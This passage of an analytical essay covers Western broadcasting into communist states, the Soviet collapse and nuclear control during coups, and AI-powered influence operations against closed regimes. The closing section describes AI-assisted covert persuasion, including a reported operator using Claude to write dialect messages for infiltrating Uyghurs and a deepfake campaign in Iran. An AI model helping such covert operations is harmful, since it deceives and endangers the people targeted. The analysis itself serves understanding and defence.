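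The Soviet study also recorded why people listened. About 69% wanted music and entertainment, compared with about 20% of the travellers. About 45% wanted news and information. Asked whether they trusted the information on Western radio, 37% said they did at least partly, 32% said they did not, and the rest gave no opinion. Actual trust was probably higher, because some people would have been reluctant to tell a Soviet interviewer that they believed Western broadcasts.

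### Hungary in 1956

The Hungarian revolt was the most serious case in which broadcasters were accused of doing harm. Radio Free Europe's Hungarian editors distrusted Imre Nagy, the reform communist who became prime minister on the second day of the revolt, and wrongly blamed him for calling in Soviet troops. The station was attacking the leader most likely to deliver the gradual reform that American policy favoured.

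Some programmes gave military advice, including how to fight tanks. One on 27 October implied that foreign help would come if the rebels set up a central military command. On 4 November, as Soviet forces attacked Budapest, a press review quoted a British newspaper's prediction that pressure on Washington to send military help would become irresistible if the Hungarians held out for a few days.

The CIA's reviews mostly cleared the station. Meyer (1956), in *Review of Radio Free Europe Hungarian Broadcasts*, told the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that the broadcasts had neither incited the revolt nor promised outside intervention. Cord Meyer supervised the stations, so his review was not independent. Dulles separately told Eisenhower, in *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Dulles) to the President*, that the station had followed its guidance "with minor deviations".

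William Griffith, the station's American policy adviser, was more critical. He reviewed 308 programmes and found that 16, or about 5%, distorted facts or broke policy. The West German government investigated separately because the station was on its territory. It also found no promise of armed help, but it criticised remarks that listeners could have misunderstood.

Many listeners did misunderstand. Nearly 40% of Hungarian refugees thought Western broadcasts had given the impression that the United States would fight for Hungary, according to the Hoover Institution. Refugees may not have been typical listeners, and Radio Free Europe was not their only source. Two small émigré stations, one in West Germany and the other using Spanish transmitters, had explicitly promised military help, and jamming made it easy to confuse one station with another. RFE/RL's *RFE and the Hungarian Revolution*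 (2016) also attributes the false hope to the tone of some commentaries and the very existence of the broadcasts.

Afterwards, Radio Free Europe replaced the leaders of its Hungarian service, dismissed some of the staff and tightened American supervision. It stopped giving tactical advice and adopted a calmer tone, which it kept during the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 and the Polish crisis of 1980–81.

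The new rules made broadcasting less dangerous for listeners and probably for the regimes too. Soviet nuclear weapons may have contributed to the change, since they helped keep Eisenhower out of Hungary, but the deaths in Budapest were reason enough for it.

### Poland and Chernobyl

Western broadcasts were most useful to movements that already existed. When workers at the Gdańsk shipyard went on strike in August 1980, the Polish government cut the city's telephone links to the rest of the country. Western correspondents and Polish dissidents got the news out, and Radio Free Europe broadcast it back into Poland, where workers in other cities learned what the strikers were demanding. Moscow resumed jamming Voice of America, the BBC and Deutsche Welle on 20 August, six days into the strike, according to the Cold War Radio Museum.

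Radio also helped Solidarity after martial law drove it underground. Its activists could print a leaflet for a few thousand people, and if a copy reached Munich, an announcer could read it to millions. This made the CIA's printing equipment more valuable than its modest cost suggests. But the broadcasts could not stop the arrests in December 1981, and the union was not legalised again for more than seven years.

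In the Soviet Union, Western radio had trouble winning sympathy for Solidarity. Parta attributes this to a public that felt directly threatened and to state media that played on its fears. The broadcasts had many listeners at the time, so people could hear both accounts of Poland and still prefer the government's.

The Chernobyl disaster suited foreign radio much better, because listeners urgently needed facts their government was hiding. A reactor exploded in Soviet Ukraine early on 26 April 1986, but Moscow said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after monitors in Sweden had detected radiation. National History Day's *Three Crises*, a student history project, says people turned first to Western radio, then to television, then to word of mouth.

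Western reporting on Chernobyl was not always right. An American news agency reported 2,000 deaths, whereas about 30 people died in the first few months. But while Soviet officials were letting children in Kiev march in the May Day parade, Western stations were correctly reporting that there had been a serious accident.

Western radio's weekly reach in the Soviet Union fell from 25.6% in 1985 to 18.9% in 1986, despite the Chernobyl disaster that year. Parta attributes the fall to Soviet media becoming livelier and less censored under Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power in 1985. A regime can evidently win back listeners by telling them more, but it then gives up some control over what they know.

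### Did West German television weaken East Germany's regime?

Audience surveys cannot show how broadcasts affected people's opinions, because critics of a regime are more likely to tune in. East Germany offers a better test, because West German signals hardly reached the area around Dresden or the far north-east, for geographic reasons unrelated to residents' politics. Across East Germany as a whole, more than 70% of people watched West German broadcasts, according to the regime's own surveys, cited in Engelsberg Ideas' *How the GDR fell in love with the West*.

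Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, used this accident to estimate how West German television affected support for the East German regime. Using formerly secret surveys that an East German research institute carried out shortly before the regime fell, they compared support in places with and without reception, then adjusted for people who had reception but didn't watch.

In a simple version with invented numbers, support is 50% where 5% of people watch and 58% where 85% watch. Support differs by 8 percentage points and viewing by 80. Dividing 8 by 0.8 gives an estimated effect of 10 points among people who watch only because they can get the signal.

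Kern and Hainmueller found that West German television made people more satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of the regime. They show that East Germans used it mainly for entertainment, which they argue made daily life more bearable.

The result depends on the areas being alike in everything except reception. If Dresden had worse housing or a stronger tradition of dissent, the estimated effect of television would wrongly include the effects of those differences. People in Dresden may also have resented missing programmes that other East Germans enjoyed. They could still hear Western radio, so the study compares people who had Western radio and television with people who had only Western radio. It does not show what would have happened if the regime had kept out all foreign news.

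Contented viewers might still have joined a revolt once they saw others protesting. Kern tested this in a later article, summarised in The Monkey Cage (2011), by matching counties without West German television to similar counties that had it. If news footage of successful protests had encouraged people to join in, protest in 1989 should have spread more readily in the counties with reception. Kern found no evidence that it did. In 2015 Charles Crabtree, David Darmofal and Kern repeated the test with a method that allows for protests spreading between neighbouring counties, and again found no effect.

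These studies measure differences between counties, so they could miss an effect on the whole country. On the night of 9 November 1989, West German news programmes reported that the Berlin Wall was open while guards were still keeping it closed, which helped draw crowds to the crossings. People in counties without West German television would have felt the consequences just as much.

### From listening to revolt

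A regime loses its monopoly on news when people hear a foreign station, but it is not in danger until many of them act. Some listeners wanted only music, and others didn't trust the news. Those who believed it still had to decide whether protesting was worth the risk. That depended on whether they expected others to join them and whether they thought soldiers would shoot, and they couldn't judge either from their own disbelief in the official news.

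The Soviet figures fit this well. A quarter of adults heard Western radio every week for at least ten years without a mass revolt. In *Some Observations on the Impact of Western Broadcasting to the USSR* (2007), Parta accepts that before the late 1980s the broadcasts may have done little more than reinforce the views of roughly one in eight urban adults who were already highly critical of the system. But Parta thinks the broadcasts also gave a larger group of moderates the information they needed to become critical, and that change became possible when the two groups found common ground. The data are consistent with this account but cannot prove it.

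There is better evidence that radio affected a vote. The economist Javier García-Arenas compared places in Russia where shortwave conditions made Radio Liberty easier or harder to hear. Boris Yeltsin, who opposed the Communist establishment in the Russian presidential election of June 1991, did better where reception was good. Once the regime allowed a competitive election, a station could plausibly change votes even if it couldn't start a revolt, because casting a secret ballot is much safer than facing soldiers in the street.

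### How Moscow responded

The Soviet government took the broadcasts seriously. Besides jamming them, it attacked them in possibly thousands of press articles and punished people for spreading what they had heard. It also tried to compete by launching Mayak, a domestic station with more news and livelier music, in 1964 and *Vremya*, a modern television news programme, in 1968.

Some Soviet allies turned to violence against the broadcasters. In 1978 a Bulgarian agent in London murdered Georgi Markov, an exiled writer who broadcast for the BBC and Radio Free Europe. In February 1981 a bomb injured several people at Radio Free Europe's Munich headquarters. The terrorist Carlos the Jackal organised the attack with Romanian support.

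There seems to be no record of Moscow threatening to use nuclear weapons over broadcasting. Jamming and police work did much to counter the broadcasts without risking war. Soviet nuclear weapons did not deter the West from broadcasting, since Radio Free Europe went on air less than a year after the first Soviet test.

Moscow used jamming as a bargaining chip. It stopped jamming Voice of America and the BBC in June 1963, during talks on a nuclear test ban, and again in 1973, when relations with the West improved. It resumed jamming during the crises in Czechoslovakia and Poland. At the 1986 Reykjavik summit, which was mainly about nuclear arms, Gorbachev offered to stop jamming Voice of America if Soviet radio could reach more Americans.

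The CIA sometimes treated an angry reaction from communist regimes as proof that its clandestine radio programmes were succeeding. According to Cold War Vignettes (2026), the agency had no organised audience research in the early years and judged the programmes partly by how those regimes responded. But a government's anger shows only that it feared the broadcasts, and the East German results suggest that such a fear can be mistaken.

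### American broadcasting since 2025

In March 2025 President Trump ordered the US Agency for Global Media, which oversees Voice of America and funds Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, to shrink as far as the law allowed. Kari Lake, his choice to run Voice of America, put its entire workforce on leave and cut off the other broadcasters' funding (Stelter 2026, *Judge says Kari Lake unlawfully ran USAGM, voids Voice of America layoffs*). In 2024 Voice of America had reached an estimated 354 million people a week in 49 languages (CBS News, *Judge voids Kari Lake's actions as acting CEO of U.S. media agency*).

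Congress and the courts have undone part of this. In April 2025 a court made the administration restore $12 million to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, whose lawyers said it would otherwise have to close by June. Telegraf reported that Congress agreed on $653 million for the whole agency for 2026, more than four times what the administration had requested to wind it down. That includes $199.5 million for Voice of America and $112.5 million for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. Fox News' *Unity wins out as Republicans swallow $643M in funding for Trump-opposed media* gives a slightly lower total and calls it a 25% cut.

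In March 2026 a federal judge, Royce Lamberth, ruled that Lake had run the agency unlawfully and voided the layoffs. He also ordered the agency to bring back 1,042 employees it had put on leave, but an appeals court put their return on hold. As a result, 420 of them were still at home on full pay in July, at a cost of about $1.6 million a week, according to The UnPopulist's *Trump's Botched Shuttering of Voice of America Means That Taxpayers Are Paying* (2026). On 10 November an appeals court ruled that Michael Abramowitz's removal as director of Voice of America was also unlawful, as Katz (2026) reported in *Appeals Court Rules Kari Lake Illegally Fired Voice of America Director*.

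Voice of America is still far smaller than it was. By October 2026 it was broadcasting in only eight languages, according to *Timeline of the VOA shutdown*, which is maintained by the station's supporters at Save VOA. ČT24's *Trumpova vláda propustila ředitele Hlasu Ameriky nelegálně, rozhodl soud* lists Mandarin, Korean, Persian, Dari and Pashto among the remaining languages. On 30 November journalists and unions asked the court to make the U.S. Agency for Global Media disclose its plans for reviving the station (Brill, *Reporters, Unions Want USAGM To Explain VOA Revival Plan*, 2026). The next day a Senate committee voted 12 to 9 to approve Sarah Rogers, a State Department official, to lead the agency (Jewish Insider, *Senate panel advances Sarah Rogers to lead U.S. Agency for Global Media*, 2026). The full Senate has yet to vote.

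The administration justified the cuts by accusing the agency of waste and political bias, and did not cite fear of a nuclear-armed rival. Voice of America thus went off the air in 41 languages because of domestic politics, which no foreign government had managed to bring about with missiles or jamming.

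## Why did the Soviet Union collapse without using its nuclear weapons?

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991 without a foreign invasion, while it still had roughly 30,000 nuclear warheads. The regime lost power to its own citizens and officials. The Soviet Union is the only nuclear-armed great power to have collapsed so far.

### What brought the regime down

The Soviet economy was barely growing by the early 1980s, and in 1986 the price of oil, its main export, roughly halved. Mikhail Gorbachev's economic reforms then made things worse by letting factories pay higher wages while the state kept most prices fixed, so people had more money and the shops had less to sell. By 1991 the Soviet republics were withholding taxes, and Moscow was printing money to cover the shortfall.

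The Soviet Union collapsed partly because Gorbachev's political reforms removed much of what had kept it stable. Looser censorship let people discuss the regime's crimes and failures, and competitive elections let nationalists in the Baltic republics, Georgia and Ukraine win office. Boris Yeltsin also won office this way, becoming the elected president of Russia, the largest republic, in June 1991. Economic failure does not explain the collapse by itself, since North Korea's regime survived a famine. The historian Stephen Kotkin has argued that the Soviet system was stagnant but stable before Gorbachev, and could have lasted for years.

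Many Communist officials then changed sides. Almost all the republics' party chiefs ended up leading independent states, according to the National Security Archive (2021), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents. Leonid Kravchuk, a career party official in Ukraine, took over the cause of the nationalists and dissidents and became president.

Gorbachev used force several times but never sustained it. Soviet troops killed about 20 people in Tbilisi in April 1989, more than 130 in Baku in January 1990 and 14 in Vilnius in January 1991. After Tbilisi and Vilnius, Gorbachev denied having given the order, so officers learned that they might be blamed for the next crackdown. China's leaders, who faced huge protests in 1989, sent in the army and then made mass arrests, and their regime survived.

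### How much did Western pressure contribute?

One explanation for the Soviet collapse is Western economic and military pressure. In the 1980s the United States greatly increased its military spending, announced a missile defence programme, restricted exports of technology and armed the rebels fighting Soviet troops in Afghanistan. The writer Peter Schweizer argues that the Reagan administration also persuaded Saudi Arabia to pump more oil and drive down the price. On this view, the pressure convinced Soviet leaders that they could not compete without reform, and the reforms destroyed the system.

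Each step of this argument is open to doubt. The Soviet military was already consuming perhaps 15% of national output before Reagan took office, and American intelligence detected no surge in spending in response to his programmes. Saudi Arabia had its own reason to pump more oil, because it had been losing customers to other producers. A Soviet leader who felt threatened could also have tightened control at home, as Yuri Andropov did in 1982 and 1983. The pressure may have strengthened the argument for reform, but it doesn't explain why Gorbachev chose to hold elections.

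Western governments may have had more influence once relations improved. Gorbachev wanted loans and food aid, and repression put that help at risk: the European Community held up some of its aid after the killings in Vilnius. But by the autumn of 1991, according to the National Security Archive's account, Gorbachev was negotiating for emergency aid because he believed it was the best way to keep the republics in the union.

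Most historians treat Western pressure as a secondary cause of the Soviet collapse. The American government was trying to prevent the final break-up when it happened, which supports their view.

### The August coup

On 18 August 1991 senior officials tried to stop a treaty that would have given the republics much more power. They included the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, and the head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov. Gorbachev was on holiday at Foros, in Crimea, with officers who looked after the president's Cheget, a briefcase of communications equipment for authorising a nuclear launch. Yazov and the chief of the general staff, Mikhail Moiseev, had the other two Chegets.

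Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, translates the officers' testimony to Russian prosecutors. At 4:32 p.m. their equipment showed that all its lines were dead. When General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, asked about the communications centre, the senior officer on duty told him that the lines had been cut. Varennikov said that this was how it should be and that it would last 24 hours. In Moscow, the colonel in charge of the system heard that a rock slide had damaged the cable. The next day the general staff ordered the officers home, and that evening they flew to Moscow in the president's plane with a briefcase whose memory somebody had erased.

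Gorbachev had no control over the nuclear weapons for about three days, but it is much less clear how much control the plotters had. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet diplomat, argues in Sokolski and Tertrais' *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (2013) that the other two briefcases gained full powers once the president's had been silent for long enough. He thinks the plotters could then have ordered retaliation if the warning system had detected an attack, but does not know whether they could have launched without one.

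Sokov also reports that the plotters raised the alert level on the morning of 19 August. A man who was then a navigator at an air base near Khabarovsk said that the specialists in charge of the nuclear weapons loaded them onto the aircraft, which he could not remember happening before. A former submarine commander said that missile submarines in the north also went on alert. Sokov thinks the plotters raised the alert level to warn the West not to interfere.

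In Tsypkin's more reassuring account, the heads of the rocket forces, navy and air force agreed among themselves to block any orders from the plotters, and operators in Moscow deactivated the two remaining briefcases after Gorbachev's disappeared. The two accounts may describe different hours of the same day, since Sokov says the alert was relaxed by the afternoon and Gorbachev's briefcase did not leave Crimea until later. Moiseev's role is also uncertain. Tsypkin says he backed the coup, but the Los Angeles Times (1991) corrected a story that had said the same, because nobody had established that he supported it.

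The coup failed in the streets of Moscow. Crowds surrounded the Russian parliament, where Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the special forces who were supposed to storm it held back. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles, and on 21 August Yazov withdrew the troops. No account suggests that anyone considered using nuclear weapons against the crowds.

The coup's failure ruined the institutions that might have saved the union. *The August 1991 Coup and Its Impact on Soviet Politics* treats the dissolution that December as a direct result of that failure. On 8 December the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed to dissolve the Soviet Union, and on 25 December Gorbachev resigned. His resignation speech annoyed Yeltsin, who refused to collect the nuclear briefcase in person, so the defence minister, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, took it to him. According to TIME, Yeltsin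 could use it only together with a second set that Shaposhnikov controlled.

### Why the weapons gave no leverage

A nuclear threat against Moscow's crowds would have been absurd, because the plotters were in Moscow too. A threat against a republic was hardly more believable. The plotters wanted to keep Ukraine, with its farms, factories and 50 million people, and a nuclear strike would have destroyed them. In the earlier model of when nuclear action is worthwhile, the chance that a strike would stop the pressure was close to zero. If Sokov is right, the plotters tried a nuclear alert, but it did not stop the pressure because the crowds around the parliament had no reason to know or care about it.

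The weapons were more useful to the people defying Moscow than to the Soviet government. During the unrest in Baku in January 1990, civilians sat on a runway to stop bombers from flying nuclear weapons out of Azerbaijan, according to a participant whom Sokov interviewed. The commander ordered the lead aircraft to fire its cannon into the runway until the civilians ran. The Soviet government then began removing its smaller nuclear weapons from most of the outer republics. By the autumn of 1991, its diplomats doubted that it could remove any more from Ukraine or Kazakhstan without those republics' consent.

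Ukraine's leaders briefly considered keeping the weapons on their territory. A Ukrainian military study found that the missiles could not deter Russia, because their minimum range was too long to hit Moscow or anything else closer than the Ural mountains. But the missiles were still useful in negotiations, and Ukraine gave up its last warheads only in 1996, after receiving money, fuel for its reactors and security assurances.

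Officers could also take the weapons with them when they changed sides. In February 1992 about half the officers of a nuclear bomber division at Uzin, near Kyiv, swore loyalty to Ukraine. Its commander said he had refused an order to move the aircraft to Russia. That May the staff of two nuclear stores at air bases also swore loyalty to Ukraine. Ukraine then physically held some nuclear weapons, though not the codes to arm them. Moscow could hardly threaten these officers with a nuclear strike, and it had no other reliable force nearby.

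Some scholars think nuclear weapons even helped cause the collapse, by making Soviet leaders feel safe enough to give up Eastern Europe. A leader who feared another invasion like Hitler's would have held on to the territory between Germany and Russia. This is plausible, but Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev recalled him saying that nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely. If Gorbachev meant it, his sense of safety didn't depend on the weapons.

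### Internal crises elsewhere

According to Bruno Tertrais, one of the book's editors, political crises have affected the control of nuclear weapons in four of nine nuclear-armed states: the Soviet Union, France, China and Pakistan.

In April 1961 four French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. France was about to test a nuclear device at Reggan, in the Algerian desert. According to the physicist Yves Rocard, General Maurice Challe, one of the rebels, phoned the officer in charge and asked him not to set it off: "keep it for us, it will always be useful". De Gaulle had already ordered an early test. Engineers sent a heavily guarded convoy to the test tower as a decoy while a colleague drove the core there in a small Citroën.

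The device exploded on the morning of 25 April, with a small fraction of its intended force. The generals had given up a few hours earlier. Tertrais finds that de Gaulle wanted the test mainly to show who was in charge, rather than to keep the bomb out of the generals' hands, as is usually said, though his officers on the spot did worry about a seizure. The rebels could not have used the device as a weapon, because it had to be assembled inside the tower. De Gaulle defeated them with a televised appeal, which many conscripts in Algeria heard on their radios and obeyed.

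China's crisis lasted longer. In 1966 Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution against supposed enemies within the party, and during it workers at the main nuclear weapons plant split into rival factions. In October 1966 the missile force fired a live nuclear warhead over populated areas to a test range in Xinjiang. A group led by Mao's nephew tried to occupy nuclear facilities, and Xinjiang's military commander, Wang Enmao, threatened to seize the test site unless Mao restrained the Red Guards, the young radicals who were attacking officials. In March 1967 the army took over the plant. By 1969 it was moving the stockpile to tunnels in the Qinling mountains, perhaps because it feared more unrest, though China also feared a Soviet attack.

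Wang's threat was the closest any of these crises came to nuclear leverage, and he was a provincial commander using it against the central government. It protected him only briefly, as he lost control of Xinjiang in 1968.

Pakistan's army has removed two prime ministers since the country began its nuclear weapons programme. When it overthrew Zulfikar Ali Bhutto in 1977, Pakistan had no bomb yet. Bhutto feared that the generals would trade the programme away, but they continued it. The 1999 coup did not change who controlled the weapons, because the army had run the programme since 1993, when a departing president handed its records to army headquarters.

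In the most recent case, the Wagner mutiny of June 2023, Yevgeny Prigozhin sent armed columns from his mercenary company towards Moscow after quarrelling with the defence ministry. *Wagner fighters neared Russian nuclear base during revolt* (2023), a Reuters investigation, traced one group that turned east towards Voronezh-45, a nuclear storage site, as far as about 100 km from the base. Ukraine's military intelligence chief, Kyrylo Budanov, claimed that fighters reached the base and found the storage doors shut, but he offered no evidence. The White House said it had no sign that any weapons were at risk. *Kremlin rejects Kiev's claim Wagner fighters reached nuclear base during mutiny*, a TASS report, says the Kremlin's spokesman called the story fake.

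Reuters' sources also said that two Russian formations ignored orders to resist. Putin could not use nuclear weapons instead, because the column was driving through Russian towns. The mutiny ended with a deal, and one source said that alarm about the nuclear site had hurried the Kremlin into it. If that is true, Russia's nuclear weapons helped the mutineers get a deal.

### Fear of what happens to the weapons

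Nuclear weapons can protect a regime without anyone threatening to use them. Foreign governments may worry that if the regime falls, nobody will know where all the warheads are or who controls them. They may then avoid putting pressure on it, or even help it survive. During the dispute over Russia's frozen reserves, Belgium's prime minister expressed the same worry about a Russian defeat.

The best-known example is President George H. W. Bush's speech in Kyiv on 1 August 1991, in which he praised Gorbachev and told Ukraine's parliament that Americans would not help people who "promote a suicidal nationalism based upon ethnic hatred". The speech does not mention nuclear weapons (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991). The evidence that they mattered comes from inside the administration, where one official feared a "Yugoslavia with nuclear weapons".

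Bush's advisers disagreed about whether a Soviet break-up would be good for America. At a meeting on 5 September, according to the National Security Archive, the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, argued that a voluntary break-up was in America's interest. The national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, saw a benefit in dividing the long-range weapons among several republics, because each could launch only a smaller attack. The secretary of state, James Baker, replied to Cheney by pointing to the bloodshed in Yugoslavia. Bush supported the central Soviet government, and told Gorbachev so in October. His reasons also included arms control and Gorbachev's help in the Middle East.

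George H. W. Bush's support did not save the union. More than 90% of Ukrainian voters chose independence on 1 December 1991, and The Washington Times (2004) judged that his Kyiv speech had little effect on them. The fear of collapse that can restrain foreigners doesn't restrain the people who are bringing the regime down.

Unlike a deterrent threat, which is most believable when the regime has firm control of its weapons, the fear of collapse is greatest when that control looks weak. Suppose a foreign government values a regime's fall at 100 and counts the destruction of a city by a stolen warhead as a loss of 10,000. If it thinks the fall carries a 2% risk of that, the expected loss is 200, and it should leave the regime alone even if the regime would never launch anything. At a risk of 0.5%, the expected loss is 50, and trying to bring the regime down becomes worthwhile.

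Outsiders can therefore weaken this protection by making the warheads safer. After the August coup, Senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev whether he had kept control of the weapons throughout. Gorbachev said "absolutely", but Nunn did not believe him. Within months, Congress passed a programme by Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar to pay for securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. The programme worked through the new governments and helped remove the warheads from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The United States needed someone reliable to control the weapons, and once Yeltsin could do that, it no longer needed Gorbachev.

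Western officials had the same fear during the Wagner mutiny. The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, called it "an internal matter for the Russians to figure out", according to The Washington Times (2023), but said turmoil in a nuclear power was a concern. SpaceWar quotes a White House spokesman, John Kirby, as saying American diplomats had raised their worries with Russian officials at the time. It is hard to tell whether this fear limited what they did. Prigozhin was under American sanctions and had fought brutally in Ukraine, so they had little reason to want him in the Kremlin anyway.

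### Would another regime go as quietly?

The Soviet Union was unusual because its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had started the reforms himself and did not want to rule by killing people. The men who tried to replace him were more willing to use force, but they were disorganised, and their figurehead, Vice President Gennady Yanaev, was drunk for much of the coup. A more ruthless group might have stormed the parliament on the first night. It still would have had no use for nuclear weapons in Moscow, but it might have been more dangerous to foreigners it blamed for the unrest.

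Soviet leaders had no obvious foreigner to blame in 1991. Kryuchkov had told the Soviet parliament that June that the CIA was recruiting agents of influence among Soviet citizens, but the American president was publicly supporting Gorbachev. A regime that discovered a real foreign campaign to overthrow it would have somebody to threaten, so the Soviet case is weak evidence of how such a regime would act.

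Losing power was also fairly safe. Gorbachev received a pension and a country house, party bosses became presidents, and factory managers often came to own their factories. Even the coup plotters went free under an amnesty in 1994. Kim Jong Un could not count on similar treatment. In the earlier model, a leader with a comfortable exit has much less reason to take nuclear risks than one who expects to be executed.

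Other rulers have studied the collapse closely. In a speech to party officials in December 2012, Xi Jinping reportedly complained that nobody in the Soviet Communist Party had been man enough to stand up and resist. He blamed much of the collapse on the party's loss of control over the army.

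## How far could AI-powered influence operations reach into a closed state?

Xi Jinping reportedly blamed the Soviet collapse on Communists whose ideals and convictions had wavered. Foreign governments that want to weaken such convictions in China, Russia or North Korea can now use large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, which Cold War broadcasters did not have. A model can hold a huge number of written conversations at once, in most major languages and under any name its operator chooses.

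### What AI adds to broadcasting

A radio broadcast gives every listener the same script, but operators can use a language model to find out why a particular person is unconvinced and answer that objection. The model can also tailor its arguments to the person's job or home town, and it writes fluently enough to pass for a local. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an operator aligned with China who knew no Arabic but was trying to infiltrate Uyghurs in Syria. Claude drafted messages in the regional dialect and translated the replies as they arrived.

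Each conversation costs very little, so one operator can run many. The operator can also control hundreds of accounts that seem to belong to different people who independently agree.

| | Shortwave radio | AI conversations through false accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Anyone with a receiver, about a quarter of Soviet adults a week | Only people online, on platforms the operator can enter |
| Cost | Over $300 million for the Munich stations by 1969 | Cents per conversation, plus accounts that platforms keep deleting |
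| Trust | A known station earns it over years | An invented person can win it quickly and lose it on exposure |
| Deniability | Poor, since listeners know the station's name | Good at first, though AI companies have exposed many operators |
| Ease of blocking | Hard, because jamming is expensive and has gaps | Easier, because the regime controls the network |

For a closed state, the most important difference between shortwave radio and AI chat is probably how easily the regime can block them. A shortwave signal crosses the border without using any equipment the regime owns, while a chat message depends on cables, phone networks and app stores that the regime owns or can threaten. AI makes the conversation much better but does little to get messages past these controls.

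### How persuasive is AI?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Two models were tested both ways, and a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message for one and 52% for the other. A month later, 36–42% of one model's effect remained.

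*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports an estimate that the most persuasive combination of settings would shift opinion by 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who had disagreed at first.

Tailoring messages to individuals mattered much less than its reputation suggests. Giving the model information about the person added 0.43 points on average, and no method of tailoring added more than one point. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked better, but the settings that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Extra training raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, which matched a much larger commercial one. Models of that size can run on a laptop, so a poorly funded exile group or a provincial propaganda office could use one.

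Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one, though other studies have found that conversation helps.

People's opinions of politicians are harder to change than their opinions on policies. Before the 2024 US presidential election, David Rand and colleagues had 2,306 Americans chat with a model that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. According to Vargiu and Nai, support for the model's candidate rose by 2–3 points out of 100, and about a third of that rise remained a month later. Most Americans already had firm views of Trump, while few people had thought hard about all 707 issues in the British experiments. Russians have had more than 25 years to form a view of Putin, so the 2–3 points may be a better guide than the British results to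 what a conversation about him could achieve.

The newest work, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compares AI with skilled people, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and by 9.7 after practising against the AI. In the same experiments, the AI moved opinion by about 13.9 points.

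The AI won mainly by writing more. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it argued as well as the coached champions, but no better. An operation that has to pass as human must use this slower version, because a supposed friend who replies with 300 words in under a second is obviously a machine. An operator could still run thousands of copies of it.

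In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. A foreign government would therefore have to keep talking to the same people, as Radio Liberty did.

AI can also get people to act, at least when the act is easy. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed, whereas most of the change in opinion was among people who had disagreed.

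### Would it work on frightened people?

The participants in these experiments volunteered, were paid and had nothing to fear from an honest answer. A Russian engineer who gets a stranger's message about the war has good reason to delete it, because the stranger may be a policeman. Signing one of the British petitions required a real name and an email address, which in a police state could help to convict the signer.

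AI also makes it easier for the police to set traps. Soviet intelligence needed real people to run its false resistance groups in the Baltic states, but a security service can now use a language model to pose as a dissident and write to thousands of people. Once the public knows this, people will be less likely to reply to foreign influence operations.

Regimes can also warn people that a source is hostile. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested this idea on economic misconceptions and found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that a model could still change people's minds when they thought it was human. An operator can therefore hide its use of AI without losing much persuasive power,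 and probably gains a lot by hiding the foreign sponsor.

Effects may also be larger in closed states, because people there have heard fewer of the arguments. The best evidence comes from the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang, who gave university students in Beijing free tools for getting past China's internet filter and followed them for 18 months. Access alone made almost no difference, because few students used it to read sensitive news. The researchers also used quizzes about foreign news to encourage some students to read it for a while. Those students kept reading it after the quizzes ended, and their political views changed substantially.

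An AI conversation could provide that kind of encouragement. But the students were young, educated and already online, and they passed little of what they learned to their friends. Chen and Yang measured what students believed and intended to do, and defying the police is a much larger step.

### What have real campaigns achieved?

The closest real test of an AI-powered influence operation against a closed regime took place in Iran. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) traced more than 50 false accounts on X that urged Iranians to overthrow their government, and they think an Israeli government agency or one of its contractors most likely ran the accounts.

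On 23 June 2025, during the twelve-day war, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, which holds many political prisoners. While the strikes were reportedly still going on, one of the accounts posted an AI-generated video of the prison gate exploding, and several international news outlets republished it as real. The accounts then told people the area was safe and urged them to come and free the prisoners. One such post got 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes, but the others got almost no response, and no crowd came. A later AI-generated protest song imitating three well-known Iranian singers had 466 views on YouTube.

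The campaign fooled journalists but did not start a revolt. X is blocked in Iran, so people there needed software to get around the block before they could see the posts, and it was dangerous to walk towards a prison that had just been bombed. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the campaign was built around air strikes that a nuclear-armed regime would probably not have faced. Nuclear weapons may therefore limit what an influence campaign can attempt by deterring the military action that would support it.

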